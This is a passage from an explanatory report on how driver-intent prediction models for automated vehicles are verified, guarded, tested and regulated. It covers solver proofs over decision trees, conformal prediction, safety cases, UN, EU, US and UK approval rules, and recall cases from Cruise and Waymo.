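To prove the condition, a solver assumes the opposite, that the lorry is over the line and moving left but the probability is below 50%, and looks for a contradiction. Only the 40% and 5% paths give less than 50%. The 5% path requires the lorry to be at least 0.2 metres short of the line, which contradicts the assumption. The 40% path doesn't depend on the line, so the proof fails, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as a lorry 0.1 metres over the line, moving left at 0.5 m/s into a gap of 15 metres. The tree gives this lane change a probability of only 40% because the gap is short, which also makes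 the lane change dangerous. An engineer could add a question about the line to that path and run the solver again.

A person could check four paths by hand, but a solver becomes useful when several trees determine the answer together, as in *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021). *GRIT* infers which exit a vehicle will take at a junction or roundabout. Each possible exit has its own tree, with at most seven questions on any path. The tree gives the likelihood of the vehicle's behaviour if it were heading for that exit, and the system combines this with how often vehicles took each exit in the training data. Two trees of that depth could have 128 end points each, giving 16,384 combinations. Z3, a solver for logical formulas that include numerical conditions, took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree to check a statement.

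Brewitt and colleagues proved that, at one T-junction, the model always rates turning left as most likely for a vehicle in the left-turn lane. The equivalent statement for the straight-on lane failed because the solver found a counterexample, in which the model gave an 80% chance of turning left to a stationary vehicle angled slightly to the left and still 78 metres from its exit. Brewitt and colleagues considered that prediction reasonable and proved a weaker statement, that the model always gives a vehicle in this lane more than a 20% chance of going straight on. In the counterexample that chance was 20.14%, so the limit could hardly be higher. Whether 20% is enough depends on how the car uses the prediction.

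They also checked more general statements on all 47 trees from four sites. One was that being in the correct lane for an exit never makes that exit less likely, if nothing else changes. It held for 43 trees.

Making such proofs possible reduced accuracy only slightly. An LSTM was the most accurate method overall, but GRIT was about as accurate at two of the sites and only slightly less accurate at the other two. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) extends GRIT to handle vehicles that the car can't see. One of its proofs shows that, at a junction with two possible exits, hiding the oncoming lane never makes the model more certain. An LSTM was again more accurate than the extended model, including at a roundabout that neither had trained on. Neither study covers motorway lane changes.

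### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network has no short list of paths to check. The small classifier described earlier has 64 hidden units, each either at zero or active, which gives up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Instead of checking each one, most verifiers calculate bounds. They start with a range for every input, work out a range for each hidden unit, and continue to the output. If the lower bound on the probability of a lane change is 55%, the probability can't fall below 50% anywhere in the region, and the proof is complete.

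The calculated range may be much wider than the real one. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units both output that input, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but treating the two units' ranges as independent gives −1 to 1. Better methods track how each unit depends on the input and divide the input region into smaller pieces. A range that is too wide can make the check inconclusive, but it can't produce a false proof.

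The table lists four of the problems that current verifiers attempt, as described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Network | Parameters | Region to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
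| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The winning tool produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main part of the competition. The size of the input region clearly matters as well as the number of parameters, since the larger networks come with very small regions. It should be possible to verify a lane-change classifier with 2,563 parameters and 36 inputs, at least for narrow ranges of speed and distance. The verifiers also need checking, because three of the seven tools gave some wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated the condition on one computer but not on another because of rounding.

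Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bounds to driving, though to steering rather than intent. Their four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 hidden units and steer a simulated car from camera images. At each point on a route, they took one image in clear weather and another in fog, at night or in low sun, and considered every blend of the two:

blended image = clear image + s × (other image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

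One unknown number replaces thousands of independent pixels, which keeps the bounds tight. Ghalan and colleagues then calculated how far the steering could drift on average along the route, relative to the limit at which the car would leave its lane. On an urban road, a network trained only in clear weather drifted by 0.37 times the limit in full low sun but by 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60, a failure that checking only the full-strength images would have missed.

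However, the same network left its lane on every lap it drove in full low sun, even though the calculated drift was well within the limit, so the calculation evidently leaves out something that matters. Conversely, a network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed verification, because the drift could exceed the limit if the strength of the fog or darkness changed from point to point in the worst possible way.

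### Writing the condition down

A proof is only as useful as its description of the input region. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so engineers approximate them with small regions around recorded examples. Ghalan and colleagues had this problem when they tried to describe fog with a standard formula. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they dropped the formula.

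Speeds and distances are easier to describe than fog, but they are still not easy to describe. De Cristofaro and colleagues' settings imply a three-second history of 2,700 numbers. If an engineer restricts only the last frame, the solver may return a history in which the lorry jumps ten metres between frames, so the engineer also has to add limits that link each frame to the next. Even GRIT's counterexample describes a vehicle at zero speed that is still decelerating at 1 m/s², which could last only an instant.

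The output condition is harder still. The right prediction is clear for a lorry that is already crossing the line, but three seconds earlier, two lorries may move identically although only one is about to pull out, so there is no single right answer to verify. I think this is the main limit on proofs about intent, because they work best once the manoeuvre has begun, when a prediction is least needed. Statements about how inputs should affect the output, like the one about being in the correct lane, can at least cover earlier moments.

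Another option is to require that small changes to the input never make a forecast much worse. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, do this for pedestrians with randomized smoothing, the method of adding noise to many copies of the input. If a share p of the noisy copies gives acceptable forecasts, the guarantee covers input changes up to:

radius = size of the noise × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the noise is 0.3 metres and all 1,000 copies give acceptable forecasts, p is at least 99.3% (at 99.9% confidence) and the radius is 0.74 metres. The radius applies to the whole recorded path, so if all eight past positions of one pedestrian shift equally, each can shift by only 0.26 metres.

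In these examples, a forecast counted as acceptable if its average error was no larger than a limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at between two and five metres. Even a two-metre error can place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road. The calculation also requires the path the pedestrian actually took, so it applies to recorded scenes and not to a car in traffic. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports final errors 1% to 6% higher with its smallest noise level, while in *TrajRS* the largest noise level raised one model's average error from 0.21 to 0.59 metres.

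### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require anyone to describe the inputs or look inside the model. It turns a forecast into a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability:

1. Run the trained model on 999 vehicles that it did not train on, using one moment from each, and measure each error three seconds ahead.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 950th, which might be 1.8 metres.
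4. On the road, draw a circle with that radius around each forecast position.

If the next vehicle is comparable with the 999 vehicles, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places, its error is no larger than the 950th recorded error, so the circle has at least a 95% probability of containing the vehicle's true position. This holds for any model, but a less accurate model produces a larger circle. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used such a step on motorway forecasts and found that it brought coverage close to the 95% target.

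The method also works for intentions if the error is defined as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the manoeuvre the driver made. If the 950th smallest error is 0.9, the car should prepare for every manoeuvre that the model gives a probability of at least 10%.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 999 vehicles a developer might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of that average, and about half the sets fall below 95%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses nuScenes to test stricter versions of the method, which reach the target for at least 90% of calibration sets. In the example above, a stricter version would use roughly the 959th error instead of the 950th, which would make the circle larger.

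### When the misses are the dangerous cases

Suppose 100 of 10,000 moments come just before a dangerous cut-in, and the circle misses the lorry in all 100. If it also misses in 400 of the other 9,900, the total is 500 misses and coverage is exactly 95%. The guarantee holds even though the circle misses before every dangerous cut-in. The problem can be worse when predicting intentions. On highD, the program that always predicts "keep" would have 99.2% coverage while missing every lane change.

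*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) warns that average coverage may not hold for particular manoeuvres or stretches of road, and calibrates each group separately. This takes more data, because each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% guarantee, and 999 vehicles would include only about ten from the dangerous 1%. The car also has to identify the group before it makes the forecast, so an engineer can group vehicles by whether they are near a slip road, but not by whether they are about to cut in.

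To limit how many intentions the car misses, an engineer can collect 999 real left lane changes and find the highest probability of "left" that the model reached in at least 950 of them, which might be 3%. If the car prepares for a left change whenever the model gives it at least 3%, it will be prepared for at least 95% of comparable left changes. This will also cause false alarms, because the model will give at least 3% to many lorries that stay in their lane.

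Adaptive versions change the radius while the car is driving. For example, the radius could grow by 19 centimetres after every miss and shrink by 1 centimetre after every hit, which balances out at one miss in 20. This can restore the average miss rate when traffic differs from the calibration data, such as when a model calibrated on straight driving meets turns. But the radius grows only after a miss, and the first miss may be a collision. Even if the average is right, the misses could still all be cut-ins.

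Raising the coverage or lengthening the horizon makes the regions larger. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026) note in *eCP* that the regions can grow until the guarantee is uninformative. In the earlier example, a car passed a lorry with 1.55 metres between them. If the region extends more than that sideways from the lorry's forecast position, a car that avoids every such region can't overtake.

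### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some guards run in the car alongside the intent model. One kind measures how far the current input is from the training data, or how much several separately trained networks disagree, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. If the check runs once a second and 0.1% of results in ordinary driving exceed the threshold, it raises an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs.

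Such a guard may also miss the most awkward failures. In the previous section's example, a lorry pulled out although the road ahead of it was empty. The driver's decision was unusual, but the lorry's speed, its position and the empty road were all ordinary.

The guard can itself be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from camera images whether a simulated racing car or a small physical one will stay safe. They warn that when images drift from the training data, a fixed predictor often loses its calibration and makes more false-positive errors. They adapt the predictor during use, without new labels, which substantially reduces those errors. If a developer uses this method, the adapted guard is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

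### Rejecting impossible forecasts

A plausibility check compares a forecast with what a vehicle can physically do. If a model predicts that a lorry will move a full lane (3.75 metres) to the left within one second and then drive straight on, the lorry would need a sideways acceleration of at least 15 m/s². Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 can provide only about 6.9 m/s², so the car running the model can reject the forecast. The limits have to allow for emergency swerves, or the check will reject correct forecasts in emergencies.

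Barak Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, tested related checks on a robot that pushes an object across a table. He used 700 ordinary sequences of positions and commands and 5,250 altered ones, in which, for example, the positions were delayed or the order of some commands was reversed. The best check compared each position with the one predicted by a learned model of the robot's movement. It gave an altered sequence a higher score than an ordinary one 98.2% of the time. Using the highest score from several checks lowered this to 95.7%, so adding checks can make a guard worse. The test favours the best check because each alteration changed either the positions or the commands, and that check looks for disagreement between the two.

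Another option is to set the alarm threshold at the 571st smallest of 600 ordinary scores, which leaves 29 of them, or about 5%, above it. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a robot at a table, but a car that checked six neighbours once a second would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

A forecast can pass every plausibility check and still be wrong. For example, staying in the lane is always physically possible, so these checks will never catch a model that fails to predict a lane change.

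### Planning against every reachable position

The car can also plan without relying on the forecast. It can use a reachable set, which contains every position another vehicle could occupy at a given time, within stated limits on its movement. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) sets upper and lower bounds on each vehicle's position, speed and direction, then carries them forward in short time steps.

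These sets grow quickly. If a lorry driving straight ahead can accelerate sideways at up to 3 m/s², it could be 1.5 metres to either side after one second and 6 metres after two. It could cover the 1.55 metres to a passing car in about a second. A car driving 40 km/h faster than a 16-metre lorry needs almost two seconds to get past it, so a car that had to avoid every position in the set would never overtake one.

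Developers can shrink the set by assuming, for instance, that a lorry driver won't steer into a car alongside, but the guarantee then holds only if drivers behave that way. Another approach, which Or describes in a system called FORCE-OPT, builds the sets from predicted paths and calibrates their coverage. This makes the sets smaller, but the guarantee is again statistical and depends on comparable data.

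A less restrictive rule requires the car always to have a fallback, such as braking in its own lane, that would still work if the forecast were wrong. In the previous section's cut-in, the car needed a gap of only about 16 metres because the lorry kept its speed. If the lorry might also brake to a standstill at 6 m/s², the car needs 68 metres. A guard that required 68 metres would slow the car for many cut-ins that end harmlessly.

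*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves safety conditions for a car driving straight along a motorway, even when its reaction time and braking power vary within bounds. A monitor can use these conditions to override a neural network whenever it outputs an unsafe action. The paper also uses them to identify all the unsafe behaviour of two trained networks. The proof covers straight-line driving, so a lorry cutting in from the next lane needs further analysis.

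The fallback can itself be dangerous, since hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. It therefore makes sense for the car to ease off and widen the gap at the first alarm, and to brake hard only if the danger grows.

### Testing the guard

A developer can replay ordinary driving to count how often the guard intervenes unnecessarily. By the 3/n rule, showing that it causes less than one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours with no such stops. The developer can then insert faults, for example by freezing a lorry's position or replacing its forecast with another vehicle's, and measure how many the guard catches and how much time is left to respond. Some of these faults should be of kinds that were not used to set the threshold.

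Inserted faults may be easier to catch than the model's real errors. Suppose a model misses 5% of cut-ins and a guard catches 90% of inserted faults. If the guard also caught 90% of the missed cut-ins, 0.5% of all cut-ins would get past both, but if it caught only half of them, 2.5% would. The failures that stress testing and other searches have already found are therefore the best test cases, provided the developer holds some back while designing the guard.

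The model and the guard also often depend on the same sensors. If those sensors haven't detected a lorry, the guard has no forecast to reject and no reachable set to avoid, unless it allows for vehicles in places hidden from the sensors. A developer can test this by removing a lorry from the sensor data for a second or two before it pulls out. The test should be closed-loop, with traffic behind the car, because replaying a recording can't show whether the fallback itself causes a crash.

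## What must a developer show before the model may drive on public roads?

Authorities approve a vehicle, or the automated driving system inside it, and none certifies a driver-intent model by itself. The intent model matters only through its effect on how the car drives. Regulators are still discussing whether to approve even a complete driving system separately from the vehicle. The United Kingdom set out the arguments in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers on UN vehicle rules. A supplier could have its system assessed once and sell it for several types of vehicle, but the requirements would be hard to divide between supplier and manufacturer, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Separate approval would make even less sense for an intent model, because the same late prediction may be harmless in a car that keeps long gaps and cause a crash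 in one that doesn't.

The rules also depend on who is driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, explains that the new UN rules start at Level 3. At this level the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person can look away but must take over when asked. At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout, and separate rules for driver assistance apply. The same intent model could therefore face very different scrutiny in a Level 2 car than in a Level 3 car.

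### From a target for the car to a requirement on the predictor

A developer has to start with a safety target for the whole car and work out how good the intent model must be to meet it. Suppose the target is at most one collision with a vehicle cutting in per 100 million km. At the rate in the highD recordings, one cut-in every 53 km, the car will meet about 1.9 million cut-ins over that distance. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000, or about 1,890 in total, is critical, meaning that ordinary braking avoids a collision only if it starts before the other vehicle crosses the line. Suppose also that when the model predicts a critical cut-in too late, a separate guard brakes harder and prevents 90% of the collisions. The model can then be late in at most 1 / (1,890 × 0.1), or 0.53%, of critical cut-ins.

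The developer presents this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One branch might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On motorways, the model predicts at least 99.5% of critical cut-ins early enough for ordinary braking. |
| Argument | The limit follows from the collision target. The tests cover the gaps, speeds and vehicle types the car will meet, and use no data from training. |
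| Evidence | The model was never late in 600 independent critical cut-ins in closed-loop simulation. Results on recordings from new sites agree with the simulation. |
| Remaining doubt | Simulated drivers may never do some things that real drivers do. The 90% for the guard comes from inserted faults. Critical cut-ins may be more common than one in 1,000. |

The 600 cut-ins are enough by the 3/n rule, but most of the risk is in the last row, which assumes that the guard prevents 90% of collisions. If it prevents only half, the predictor can be late in only 0.11% of critical cut-ins, and showing that takes about 2,800 of them without a failure. An assessor would do better to question the 90% figure than to ask for another 600 simulations. The safety case also needs a branch on false alarms, because a model that predicted a cut-in at every moment would satisfy the present branch.

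### What the standards require of a learned component

Several engineering standards describe how to build such an argument. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and none requires the model to be interpretable.

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that changes the predicted probability of a lane change from 80% to 8%. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the work must be. For software, the evidence includes tests traced to written requirements and a measure of how much of the code those tests run. This measure is weak evidence that a neural network works, because a single input runs nearly all of its code. The small classifier described earlier could reach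 full statement coverage after one test even if all 2,563 of its parameters were badly chosen.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs because a system's intended function isn't good enough for the situation. The earlier example of a lorry that pulled out although the road ahead of it was empty falls under this standard, because no component failed and the model ran as built, but its prediction was wrong. The developer has to identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a stated criterion. The searches described in the previous sections supply this evidence, and they work on a black box.

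ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to artificial intelligence. A developer who follows it sets safety requirements for the learned component, shows that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keeps checking the component after deployment. Explainability, like robustness, is one of the properties that can support the safety argument.

UL 4600 concerns the safety case. It lists many hazards and weaknesses, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark for driving. The developer must also choose indicators that would show, once the car is on the road, that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. For the branch above, a good indicator would be the share of real cut-ins that the model predicts late.

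AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives the most specific guidance for a single model. Its six stages cover the model's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The safety requirements always include performance and robustness, and can include interpretability where safety depends on it.

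Even when a developer follows the method in a standard, an approval authority may not be able to judge the result. According to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities and the technical services that test for them lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop systems with AI. A UN group is preparing a reference document on the subject, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission in June 2027.

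### UN and EU type approval

Under type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for automated driving systems in general. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries passed identical requirements in two votes because they belong to different agreements. One vote produced UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other produced a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada and leaves each country to write its own law.

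Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

A manufacturer seeking approval will have to submit a safety case and run an audited safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must record safety data in the car, monitor the car's performance after sale, and show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. The car has to drive at least as well as a competent human.

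The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no quantitative performance thresholds and required no particular technology. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the approach relies more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer may therefore use a black-box intent model if the rest of its safety argument holds. The assessor has no fixed score to check and must judge whether the manufacturer's own criteria are strict enough.

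Some governments already want to revisit this. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. It suggested discussing whether these systems need their own requirements before anyone drafts them. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group's final proposals for the current round of amendments are due by January 2029.

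The EU has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these systems are so complex that manufacturers must supplement performance tests with documents showing that the systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

Most of the duties that the EU AI Act of 2024 sets for high-risk AI don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, accuracy and transparency. To meet the transparency requirement, a system must let its users interpret its output and use it properly, but its parameters don't have to be readable.

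### Reference drivers for cut-ins

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. It includes formulas that determine which cut-ins an automated car must be able to avoid.

The original rule uses time to collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns it into a model driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. The car has to avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle enters its lane:

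time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

The wording reproduced by Lexploria also requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a car closing on a lorry at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the limit is 1.28 seconds to collision, or a gap of 14.2 metres.

An annex to the regulation, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adds two more detailed driver models as guidance. If the model driver would avoid a collision, the situation counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too.

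The first driver ignores another vehicle until the vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², after a further 0.6 seconds.

These delays are the same however fast the other vehicle moves sideways. Suppose a lorry 2.5 metres wide, in a lane of 3.75 metres, starts moving sideways at 0.5 m/s. The model driver starts braking 1.9 seconds later, when the lorry is about 0.3 metres over the line. At 1.5 m/s, braking starts after 1.4 seconds, but by then the lorry has moved 2.1 metres. In the earlier overtaking example, the gap between the two vehicles was only 1.55 metres, so the lorry would already be in the car's path when braking started.

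The second driver looks ahead. This driver first compares the time the other vehicle needs to close the sideways distance with the time the car needs to get past:

sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + both vehicles' lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s

If this condition holds and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance, the driver brakes gently or firmly depending on the risk. With a 36-metre gap, a 4.5-metre car and a 16-metre lorry, the right-hand side is 5.2 seconds. If the vehicles are 1.55 metres apart sideways, any sideways speed above 0.3 m/s meets the condition, so many drifts that never become lane changes also meet it.

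This driver is based on the Fuzzy Safety Model from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). That study found that anticipating risks greatly reduces the number of situations classed as unpreventable, and that the model classified real traffic better than three alternatives. The regulation's driver models, which reacted only in emergencies, had allowed manufacturers to excuse collisions that a defensive driver would have avoided.

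Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both of the annex's driver models on 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, taken from a large American study of everyday driving. They reconstructed each event from video and radar, removed the human driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not responded, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

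| | First model driver | Second model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical braking time compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In the three crashes, the other vehicle had moved sideways quickly, as expected from the fixed delays. The second driver braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once for a vehicle two lanes away.

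The sample favours the human drivers, because Olleja and colleagues selected events that hadn't ended in a crash. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes. They think these drivers were average or slightly worse, and two-thirds were under 35. A "competent and careful" driver should do at least as well as they did. The study covers only cut-ins in which the human braked rather than steered, but it is still good reason to doubt the first driver as a benchmark.

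In the stress-testing example, the lorry was 11.6 metres ahead when it crossed the line, and the car hit it. The original formula requires the car to avoid a collision only if the lorry is at least 14.2 metres ahead. The first model driver would have needed a gap of about 24 metres when the lorry left its normal zone, and the actual gap was smaller. A manufacturer could therefore classify the collision as unpreventable, although the car would have avoided it if the intent model had predicted the lane change 0.4 seconds earlier. A developer who used these limits to decide which failures to repair would not repair this one.

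Regulation 185 also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard, but leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which no approach is considered better in advance. This avoids writing a poor model of that driver into law, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a lenient one unless the authority tests that choice against real near-crashes.

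### Self-certification and crash reporting in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that federal standards cover features such as brake hoses, airbags and mirrors, and mostly assume a human driver. An automated car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them all without anyone outside the company examining its intent model. A car without these controls may need an exemption, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. States have added their own rules.

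American support for the global regulation doesn't change this. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, and its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the next step as each country starting its own process. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement.

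NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed chapters include safety cases, testing methods and driverless deployment, and comments are open until July 2027. Under the agency's voluntary programme, 33 companies had submitted a safety self-assessment by March 2026, and 24 of these assessments were public. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was still finalising introductory research on AI techniques in vehicles and ways to validate them.

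The federal system therefore relies heavily on oversight after release. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes if an automated system, or a Level 2 assistance system, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA can investigate, usually over 4 to 18 months, and require a recall if it finds a defect. The Department of Transportation narrowed the reporting requirement and extended some deadlines in 2025. In 2026, NHTSA sought permission to continue the reporting for three years with lighter requirements.

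Crash reports show only some of an intent model's errors. If the model predicts a cut-in too late but the other driver swerves back, there is no crash to report. Many late predictions can pass before one causes harm; in the safety-case example, the guard prevented nine collisions out of ten. If the car does crash, the report may not show whether the car failed to detect the lorry, failed to predict the lane change, or predicted it and braked too weakly.

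UN rules include monitoring for less serious events, and the European Commission has tested measurements that might reveal them. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such measurements are useful for following trends across a fleet, but crashes are so rare that most of the moments they flagged would be harmless.

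### Authorisation in Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car in Great Britain needs authorisation in addition to the usual vehicle approval. Authorisation depends on whether the car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles intended to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

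Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. That company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information that matters. This gives the developer a strong reason to disclose a known weakness in an intent model, such as poor results on curved roads, even if the car as a whole passes its tests. The Act does not require models to be interpretable. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

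### What Waymo has published about its decisions

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more than most developers about how it decides to release new software. Its paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes a review of each release against criteria that include collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and whether the car blocks traffic. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

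All of these criteria concern the car's behaviour or the company's processes, and they can apply to any design. A late prediction would count against a release if it led to simulated collisions or harsh braking. The paper explains what Waymo considers but doesn't give the pass marks, so an outsider can't check whether a particular release deserved approval.

A record of past driving can't fully replace that check. Developers often compare their crash rates per mile with those of human drivers, but the Congressional Research Service points out that updated software may perform differently from the versions that drove those miles. A good safety record with one intent model may therefore not carry over to its replacement.

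### Should the law require interpretable models?

The case for requiring readable intent models is strongest for situations that tests cover poorly. A person reading the model might notice that it predicts lorries will pull out only when they are catching up with something, before any test includes a lorry that pulls out for another reason. Readable models would also address Japan's concern about accident investigations. An engineer could trace a late prediction to a rule, correct the rule, and explain to an authority why the correction should work in other situations.

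The case for judging behaviour alone is that readable models can also be dangerous. Regulation 157's first model driver has only a handful of parameters, all with a clear physical meaning, and anyone could read it in the annex. Yet Olleja and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested it on crashes or near-crashes, and when they ran it on such events, it crashed three times. A law requiring readability could also force a developer to use a less accurate model. It would be hard to write because DNC-IMM combines a readable filter with an unreadable network, and an end-to-end system may have no separate intent model to read.

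However, the case also shows the benefit of a readable model. Once the tests had exposed the problem, Olleja and colleagues could see that the model ignores how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways, and could suggest a remedy. With a black box, they would have needed the experiments described earlier to look for the cause, and might still have been unsure. But a law that waived the tests for readable models would be a mistake, because the tests revealed the error.

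Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report how interpretable methods compare, could be part of a safety case without banning black-box models. The developer would run a simple, interpretable intent model through the same critical cut-ins and publish both results. If the black box was late in 0.4% of them and the simple model in 3%, the developer would have a good reason to use the black box. If the figures were 0.4% and 0.5%, an authority could fairly ask how the public benefits from using a model that nobody can interpret.

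## What have recalls revealed about errors that the checks missed?

Recall filings sometimes include details missing from crash reports, such as whether a prediction was wrong, because the manufacturer must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their fleets and have often updated every car before they file. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes the company's recall notice as a way to inform the public of such an update.

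Four recall filings link a crash to a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, submitted two of them, and Waymo and Amazon's Zoox submitted one each.

### Manoeuvres that other drivers didn't make

In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. One car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise car's system predicted that the approaching car would turn right, into its path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other driver left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

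A driver's lane is normally one of the best clues to a turn, but here the car's speed was evidence against one. On a corner with a radius of 15 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can do at most about 37 km/h. Slowing to that from 64 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 18 metres, so a car still doing 64 km/h less than 18 metres from the corner probably wasn't going to turn. Cruise doesn't say how far away the car was when its system made the prediction. The police fairly put most of the blame on the speeding driver, but a driverless car has to cope with speeding drivers too.

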